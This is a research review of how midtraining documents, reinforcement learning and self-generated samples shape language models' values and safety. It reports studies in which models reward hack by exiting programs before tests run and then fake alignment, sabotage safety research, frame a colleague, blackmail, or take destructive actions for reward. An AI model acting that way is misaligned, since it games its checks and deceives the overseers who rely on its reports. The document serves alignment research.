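*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) got the same kind of result and then looked for its limits.

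Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One copy of a model with about 110 billion parameters trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. Another copy trained on text about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both copies then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In later assignments where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

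Replacing 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered how often the first model followed the charter from 90% to 13%. The opposite replacement lowered the second model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, but 2% understates how much evidence the model received. The other 98% of the assignments fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 replacements could show which motive to follow, and they all favoured the same one. Even an ideal predictor could reasonably switch to it. The practical risk is still serious, because real fine-tuning data is likely to contain some examples that reward the wrong motive.

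The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

Baines and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning after training a 26-billion-parameter model on the same documents. Both methods used assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and the model usually chose the cheapest crew. When allowed to reason first, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

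This is unusually direct evidence that the training method can affect a disposition, since the documents and the task stayed the same. One speculative explanation is that comparing prices is easier than applying several rules in order. A model that tries to follow the charter will sometimes make a mistake and lose the reward, so reinforcement learning would favour the simpler motive. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answer every time and creates no such pressure. The researchers ran most conditions only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

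### Misconduct that spreads from reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it earns a high reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any tests run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed such tricks. The models learned the tricks and then also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, as Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*.

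Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B by training it with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, using a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model cooperates with misuse, deceives its user without being asked to, or frames a colleague for breaking financial rules. The score rose as the models learned to cheat. It showed no such rise in models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes, which suggests that the cheating caused the rise, not reinforcement learning in general.

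Inoculation prompting prevented most of the damage. It changes the training prompt to tell the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny's models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. Inoculation prompting was also the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. However, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

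The predictor view offers an explanation. Suppose a tenth of the authors a model can imitate are malicious and cheat on 90% of such tasks, while the others cheat on 5%. One act of cheating then raises the probability that the author is malicious from 10% to 67%. If the prompt permits cheating and the others also cheat 90% of the time, the probability stays at 10%. So training on permitted cheating should not make the model more likely to imitate malicious authors in general.

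Reward-seeking alone would be a less natural explanation for the wider misconduct, because helping a user misuse the model earned no reward in these tests. That doesn't rule out reward-seeking agents. Baines and colleagues mention a model that Qi and colleagues (2026) trained to seek reward, which took destructive actions to get it but looked like an ordinary model in conversation.

### Can documents prevent the spread?

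If permission to reward hack works when given in the prompt, it might also work when given earlier, in training documents. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and kept doing so when challenged.

After reinforcement learning, though, the model trained on the documents was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without them. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others. Tice and colleagues also found that documents about aligned AI didn't prevent misconduct from spreading after training on a narrow fault.

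Documents did shape later behaviour when they introduced a new association. In another experiment, 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models that were trained on these documents and then learned to cheat gave much more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating alone had a comparable effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, documents can add a link between two traits more easily than they can break one formed in pretraining. They also suggest that their first set of documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct, outweighing any protective effect.

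The result covers one model and one set of tasks. The permission came through different text, at a different stage and in far greater quantity than a one-line prompt, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences made the permission fail. Baines and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who found that midtraining did influence what carried over from later training, though the effect was sensitive to the training settings.

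### The same kind of harm from a fixed dataset

Misconduct can spread beyond the training task without any reward or rollouts. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code that didn't mention the security flaws. The model then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, a term that now also covers the effects of reward hacking.

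The starting model influences where the damage appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Both findings suggest that the fault in the data and the associations already in the model matter more than the schedule.

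*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used both kinds of training to instill similar faults. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad replies, such as insecure code or wrong advice. They also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a judge model that rewarded insecure or inaccurate replies. Both methods produced emergent misalignment, but reinforcement learning with judges that rewarded good replies never did.

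This doesn't show which method spreads misconduct further, because the models differed, the prompts weren't quite the same, and one reinforcement learning run, on incorrect health advice, collapsed before the model learned the fault.

### Good dispositions from a model's own samples

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare in realistic conversations, which made up a small part of an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The resulting model did better than a baseline with the same starting point and training compute on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

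The improvement extended to subjects that the rewarded conversations didn't cover. When the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, the model also did better on alignment tests outside health. When they left health and science out of the rewarded conversations, the model still improved on health. The baseline had the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the gain comes from what the added conversations rewarded, not from extra training.

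The model also resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona, and later training on bad medical advice did less damage to its behaviour in other areas. The second result is weaker evidence because the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge might explain its extra vulnerability.

These experiments used no documents about good behaviour, and Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on such documents. Kutasov and colleagues come closer to comparing methods. They ran most of their experiments with supervised fine-tuning because it was quicker, and say reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, but give no figures. Own-sample tilting can leave good or bad dispositions, depending on what the reward reinforces, and training on fixed text can also leave either.

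### What does a score on single documents miss?

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce blackmail and similar misconduct by rejection sampling. They had Claude respond to about 10,000 scenarios that resembled their tests, and used a judge model to keep only the responses in which Claude behaved properly. Training on these lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning lowered it even less.

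The arithmetic of rejection sampling helps explain the small gain. If Claude also behaved properly in about 78% of the training scenarios, keeping only those responses moves the target by −log 0.78, or 0.25 nats. The accepted responses are mostly ones the model would have written anyway, including any in which it didn't misbehave but never considered why it shouldn't.

The researchers then added instructions to the prompt encouraging Claude to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. A judge that checks only the final action would accept both sets of responses. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning on Claude's own responses, so the difference comes from the content of the responses.

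A dataset even less similar to the tests also worked. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the misconduct rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

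The other experiments have the same problem. In the dispatching world, all 8,192 original assignments were correct under both motives, so scoring them for correctness could not have shown which motive the model was learning. With inoculation prompting, a model can write the same cheating program under two prompts and learn something different from each, so scoring only the program would not reveal the difference. A filter for good conduct would presumably have rejected the documents about misaligned AI that did no harm in most of OpenAI's tests. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026), at Anthropic, found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

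Corpus tilting and own-sample tilting share this weakness because both use a reward r(x) that depends on one text at a time. A score that accounts for the prompt and the reasons given would catch some of these cases. Other properties appear only across many texts. Korbak's example is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A single answer given with 70% confidence can't settle that, so he suggests developers may need to give feedback on a whole distribution of answers.

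## What happens when both are used during pretraining?

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, let human text and a model's own samples compete within one pretraining run. The researchers, who work at Meta, split each document into an opening and a continuation of 128 tokens. They then gather up to three kinds of candidate for the continuation:

- the original one from the document
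- a rewrite of it by a stronger model
- one or more rollouts from the same opening

A judge model scores the candidates. In the safety experiments, it judges whether each text is safe and compares the texts in pairs. A text's quality score is the share of these comparisons it wins.

The researchers tried two ways of training on these scores. Selection trains the model on the highest-scoring candidate by ordinary maximum likelihood. The other way applies DPO's preference loss to the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates. In its standard form this is

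loss = −log σ(β · [log(π_θ(best)/π₀(best)) − log(π_θ(worst)/π₀(worst))])

The loss falls as the best text becomes more likely relative to the worst. Training can therefore make the rejected text less likely as well as the chosen text more likely, whereas selection doesn't use the rejected text.

Early in training the rollouts are poor, so the judge mostly picks the human text or the rewrite. As the model improves, the judge picks rollouts more often, and the training text gradually shifts from corpus text to the model's own samples without a preset schedule. Once the judge picks rollouts most of the time, selection becomes a form of repeated self-training in which human text or rewrites are still candidates.

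The rewrites are partly human text. For the safety experiments, Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy safe continuations and rewrite only unsafe ones. Its copies overlapped with the originals in about 98% of tokens, and its rewrites of unsafe text overlapped in about 63%. Filtering would have removed both the unsafe opening and its continuation, but rewriting leaves the opening unchanged, so the model being pretrained practises continuing safely from it.

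### Training from scratch

The table shows results for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained from scratch. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's continuation to that of a pretrained Llama model of the same size.

| Training text | Safety | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human continuations | 85.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
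| Rewrites | 96.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Better of human continuation and rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| Better of rewrite and one rollout | 97.5 | 32.4 | 12.1 |

Rewriting accounts for 11.5 of the 12.3 points gained in safety. The rollouts improved quality, but only on ordinary openings. On unsafe openings, choosing between the human text and the rewrite did about twice as well as using rollouts.

Incoherent text also tends to get high safety scores, because text that makes little sense is rarely harmful. The model trained from scratch on human text scores 85.2, higher than the pretrained Llama model's 76.9, even though it almost never beats the Llama model in quality. All four models had little training. If the batches were as large as in the researchers' other experiments, each model trained on about 690 million tokens of continuation, far fewer than a model of this size normally gets.

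### Continued pretraining

Tan and colleagues ran more variants on the pretrained Llama model, training it for another 2,000 steps on web text chosen to include a lot of unsafe material:

| Further training | Safety | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Human continuations | 75.5 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
| Rewrites | 86.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
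| One rollout, no judge | 99.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Selection: rewrite or one rollout | 85.0 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| Preference loss: rewrite and one rollout | 81.9 | 60.2 | 87.2 |
| Preference loss: 16 rollouts | 88.9 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| Preference loss: 16 rollouts and human text | 91.1 | 73.6 | 77.7 |

The model with the highest safety score was trained on its own samples without any selection, and it collapsed into writing harmless, meaningless strings of words and symbols.

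Selecting between a rewrite and a rollout did no better than training on rewrites alone, so letting the model's samples compete isn't enough to explain the best results. The preference loss seems to account for much of the gain in quality. With the same candidates, a rewrite and one rollout, switching from selection to the preference loss raised quality by 11 points on ordinary openings and 35 on unsafe ones, but lowered safety by 3 points. Safety rose above the level of rewrites alone only when the researchers combined this loss with 16 rollouts. They report no run that selected from 16 rollouts by likelihood, so it's unclear how much of the safety gain comes from making rejected text less likely and how much from having more texts to choose from.

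More rollouts should help the preference loss in particular, because it needs both safe and unsafe rollouts to compare. Suppose each rollout has a 68% chance of being safe, which is the starting model's rate on test openings from the same source. Two rollouts would then include one of each 44% of the time, while 16 would include at least one of each more than 99% of the time.

The judge also matters. When the researchers always preferred the rewrite to the rollout, without using a judge, safety rose only to 77.7. Many of those pairs most likely contained a copy of harmless human text and a harmless rollout, so they taught the model nothing about safety.

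Including the human text among the candidates raised the safety score by 2.2 points, but also including the rewrite brought it back to 88.9. Each setting has only one result, so differences this small are weak evidence about which texts to include.

### How far can the judges' scores be trusted?

In the safety experiments, a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model provided the rewards, and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model, evaluated the results. Using different judges reduces the risk that a model scores well only because it learned one judge's quirks, although both judges were given the same instructions.

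The average safety score combines very different results. With the best method, the share of safe continuations on unsafe web text rose from 68.0% to 93.4%. On the harmful requests in XSTest, a set of test prompts, it rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%. Training on continuations of web text evidently improves safety less on requests. The five safety benchmarks also don't cover attacks like those of Li and colleagues, who found that rewriting harmful text could still leave a model able to produce it when attacked.

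In the main quality and factuality experiments, GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and evaluation. Training for quality raised the win rate on ordinary openings to 86.3%. In a smaller comparison with eight rollouts, the win rate was 84.3% when GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards and 72.1% when the trained Llama judge did. Some of that gap may come from using the same judge for training and evaluation, but GPT-OSS-120B's rewards also seem to train the model better. The average on standard benchmarks was 51.1% with its rewards and 49.6% with the Llama judge's, compared with 47.6% for the starting model.

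Training for factuality raised the average factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6. Much of that average depends on the judge's verdicts, but accuracy also rose from 22.4% to 27.7% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In this training, the judge instead used the human continuation from the corpus as a factual reference for checking the model's rollouts.

Tan and colleagues later had the model write a verdict on each continuation it produced. They trained the model on the continuations with the preference loss, and on the verdicts by maximum likelihood on the judge's reasoning. Li and colleagues had put verdicts into existing text, whereas these verdicts are about the model's current output, including the kinds of mistakes it makes. When the model used its verdicts to choose among eight of its own continuations, 98.2% of its choices were safe, compared with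 99.4% when GPT-OSS-120B chose.

### How early can a model learn from its own samples?

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point in pretraining at which a model's own samples are worth rewarding. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They saved copies of the model along the way and trained each one with GRPO on school mathematics problems.

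After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the usual method of fine-tuning on a worked solution to each problem before applying reinforcement learning, although the model never saw a worked solution. A 2% success rate can be enough to learn from because each problem got 32 rollouts. If all the problems were equally hard, 48% of them would get at least one correct answer.

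The earliest results were unreliable. The researchers ran the early copies with four random seeds and reported the best, according to their companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026). Some of the other runs didn't improve at all. A good and a bad run had almost identical training rewards, so a developer watching only the reward wouldn't have noticed the failure. The result at 4 billion tokens shows only that such early training can work.

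Reinforcement learning also helped less on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it still did worse than fine-tuning on solutions. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining largely closed this gap. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but barely changed the gain from reinforcement learning. How much a model can learn from its own samples therefore depends heavily on its pretraining corpus.

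Bansal and colleagues dispute the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more reliable. It raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained copy of the model, but raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32 when applied after fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems. They conclude that the fine-tuning causes the loss of variety. An early copy also has far more room to improve at 32 attempts than the stronger models that Yue and colleagues tested, and 32 attempts are few for finding rare solutions. Fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32 when it used about 23 human-verified or model-written solutions per problem instead of one.

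Bansal and colleagues ran the two kinds of training together, averaging an update from rollouts with one from worked solutions at each step. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 at every stage of pretraining. It also preserved general abilities, which fine-tuning on solutions reduced by several points. But its pass@1 was lower than with either kind of training alone.

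How much pretraining to do first also depends on the total compute budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, a better starting model helped more than additional reinforcement learning.

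Their answer was different for pass@16, where larger models gained little from reinforcement learning and further pretraining was often the better use of computation. Reinforcement learning made some correct moves common that had been nearly absent, mainly on hard puzzles, but it also reinforced wrong moves on those puzzles. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed part of the same pattern, gaining more from reinforcement learning the longer it was pretrained.

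### Which offline training prepares a model best?

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the offline method with the highest score before reinforcement learning can lead to a worse model afterwards. One method it tests trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. This method gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model the best score on logic puzzles before reinforcement learning and the worst score afterwards.

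They blame a mismatch between the author of the offline data and the model that will later write the rollouts. Offline data may teach the model to begin solutions that it would never finish in the way the original author did. Their remedy, called PEAR, weights each token by how plausible the rest of the text is for the model in training. For token t in a text of T tokens, the weight is

γ^(T−t) · product, over all later tokens, of π_θ(token)/π_β(token)

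where π_β is the model that wrote the data and γ is a constant just below 1. A simpler version gives the whole text the weight π_θ(x)/π_β(x).

The simpler version connects the two kinds of tilting. The offline data consisted of correct solutions, so their distribution was proportional to π_β(x) among correct texts. Multiplying by π_θ(x)/π_β(x) cancels π_β and leaves π_θ(x) among correct texts, which is the target of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. With the right weights, a fixed dataset can therefore replace a model's own successful samples. In practice the match is rough, because the researchers cap the weights so that a few texts don't dominate, and weighting cannot add solutions missing from the dataset.

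After the same reinforcement learning, average accuracy on mathematics was 4 to 6 points higher with PEAR than with ordinary fine-tuning for three of the models. For the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 39% with PEAR and 14% with ordinary fine-tuning. Weighting each token only by its own ratio, ignoring later tokens, made the results worse for three of the four model sizes tested. Nobody can compute π_β for a human author, so using PEAR on human text would require substituting another model for π_β. Such a substitution worked well in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but their data came from a closely related model.

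### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Most of a corpus has no answers to check. Several methods get a reward from it anyway by having the model write some reasoning in the middle of a document and then predict what comes next. They reward the model when its prediction matches the human text, which serves as the answer.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, compared two such methods with plain fine-tuning. They used 421,000 short human solutions to mathematics problems, along with 152,000 long, correct chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then went through the same final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems in every case. These are the averages over six sets of competition problems:

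| Training before the final stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written reasoning only | 48.9% | 59.0% |
| Human solutions, then model-written reasoning | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Reasoning, then rewards for predicting the next token | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Reasoning, then rewards for predicting the next sentence | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| Human solutions and reasoning mixed together | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The mixed data gave the lowest score before the final stage and the highest after it. Tang and colleagues attribute the low first score to a clash between the two formats the model had learned, terse solutions and long reasoning, and the final stage then resolved that clash. Of the different data orders, training on the human solutions first worked worst, apparently because the later training on reasoning overwrote some of what the model had learned from them.

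The prediction rewards were too easy to earn. The next-token method focuses on tokens the model is uncertain about, but in a sample of these tokens, the model could already predict nearly half without reasoning. During training, the model's reasoning shrank to a few short templates that completed the nearby text. Adding either prediction method after the mixed training left the final scores unchanged or slightly lower.

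Tan and colleagues report a better result from a similar idea. They had GPT-OSS-120B insert thoughts into ordinary text, trained Llama 3 8B on the result, and then rewarded the model for thoughts that led to a continuation matching the original. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the average over five reasoning benchmarks was:

- 12.0% with no intermediate training
- 16.5% after training on raw text
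- 34.8% after training on text with inserted thoughts
- 38.4% after that text and rewards for useful thoughts

Most of the improvement came from the inserted thoughts, which another model wrote, and less than four points came from the rewards. The starting model also matters. Qwen3 8B, which was already strong at reasoning, fell from an average of 59.0% to 42.9% after training on text with inserted thoughts, and the rewards brought it back only to 59.5%. In both papers, therefore, reinforcement learning on ordinary text plays a modest role once a model has seen good examples of reasoning.

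Another approach treats the model's own answers as pretraining text. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes a method that rewards correct answers but leaves out the question when updating their probability. It kept up with ordinary reinforcement learning for 150 steps and then collapsed, which suggests that text learned without its question needs to come from a better source than the model itself.

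*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves on-policy distillation, which replaces the reward with a teacher's probabilities, into midtraining. *PA1-OPD* (2026) has the student add only one token to an opening from a human document, then trains it to match the teacher's prediction for the token after that. This gives the student practice at continuing after its own choices while the rest of the text stays human.

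### What does it cost?

According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), on-policy training is compute-intensive because new rollouts must be generated and scored before each round of updates, which also causes part of its instability. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, both prediction methods used more than 60 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning on the same human solutions.

In Tan and colleagues' method, judging continuations can take more computation than generating them. Sixteen rollouts and a human continuation make 136 pairs to compare. As a rough rule, reading a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes 6. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads both continuations in every pair once would need about 30 times as much computation as an ordinary update of the 1.4-billion-parameter model on a full passage of 2,048 tokens. This estimate excludes the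 judge's written reasoning, its repeated verdicts and the rollouts.

Tan and colleagues tried to reduce computation by comparing every rollout with the human continuation alone. Safety fell only from 91.1 to 89.0, but quality on ordinary openings fell from 73.6 to 59.6. They accept that their method is slow, but argue that it will become worthwhile when developers have plenty of computing power and little new text to train on. Using only human text and rewrites at the start would avoid generating rollouts when they rarely win the comparison.

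Using smaller groups of rollouts also saves computation. Bansal and colleagues found that 5 rollouts per problem reached about the same final accuracy as 64, with much less computation. At a success rate of 2%, 320 rollouts give about six groups with at least one correct answer if they are split into groups of 5, but fewer than four if they are split into groups of 64. Larger groups extract more from each problem, which matters when problems are scarcer than computing power.

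Corpus tilting also has a cost advantage because developers can reuse a scored or rewritten corpus for every later model, while rollouts soon go out of date even for the model that generated them.
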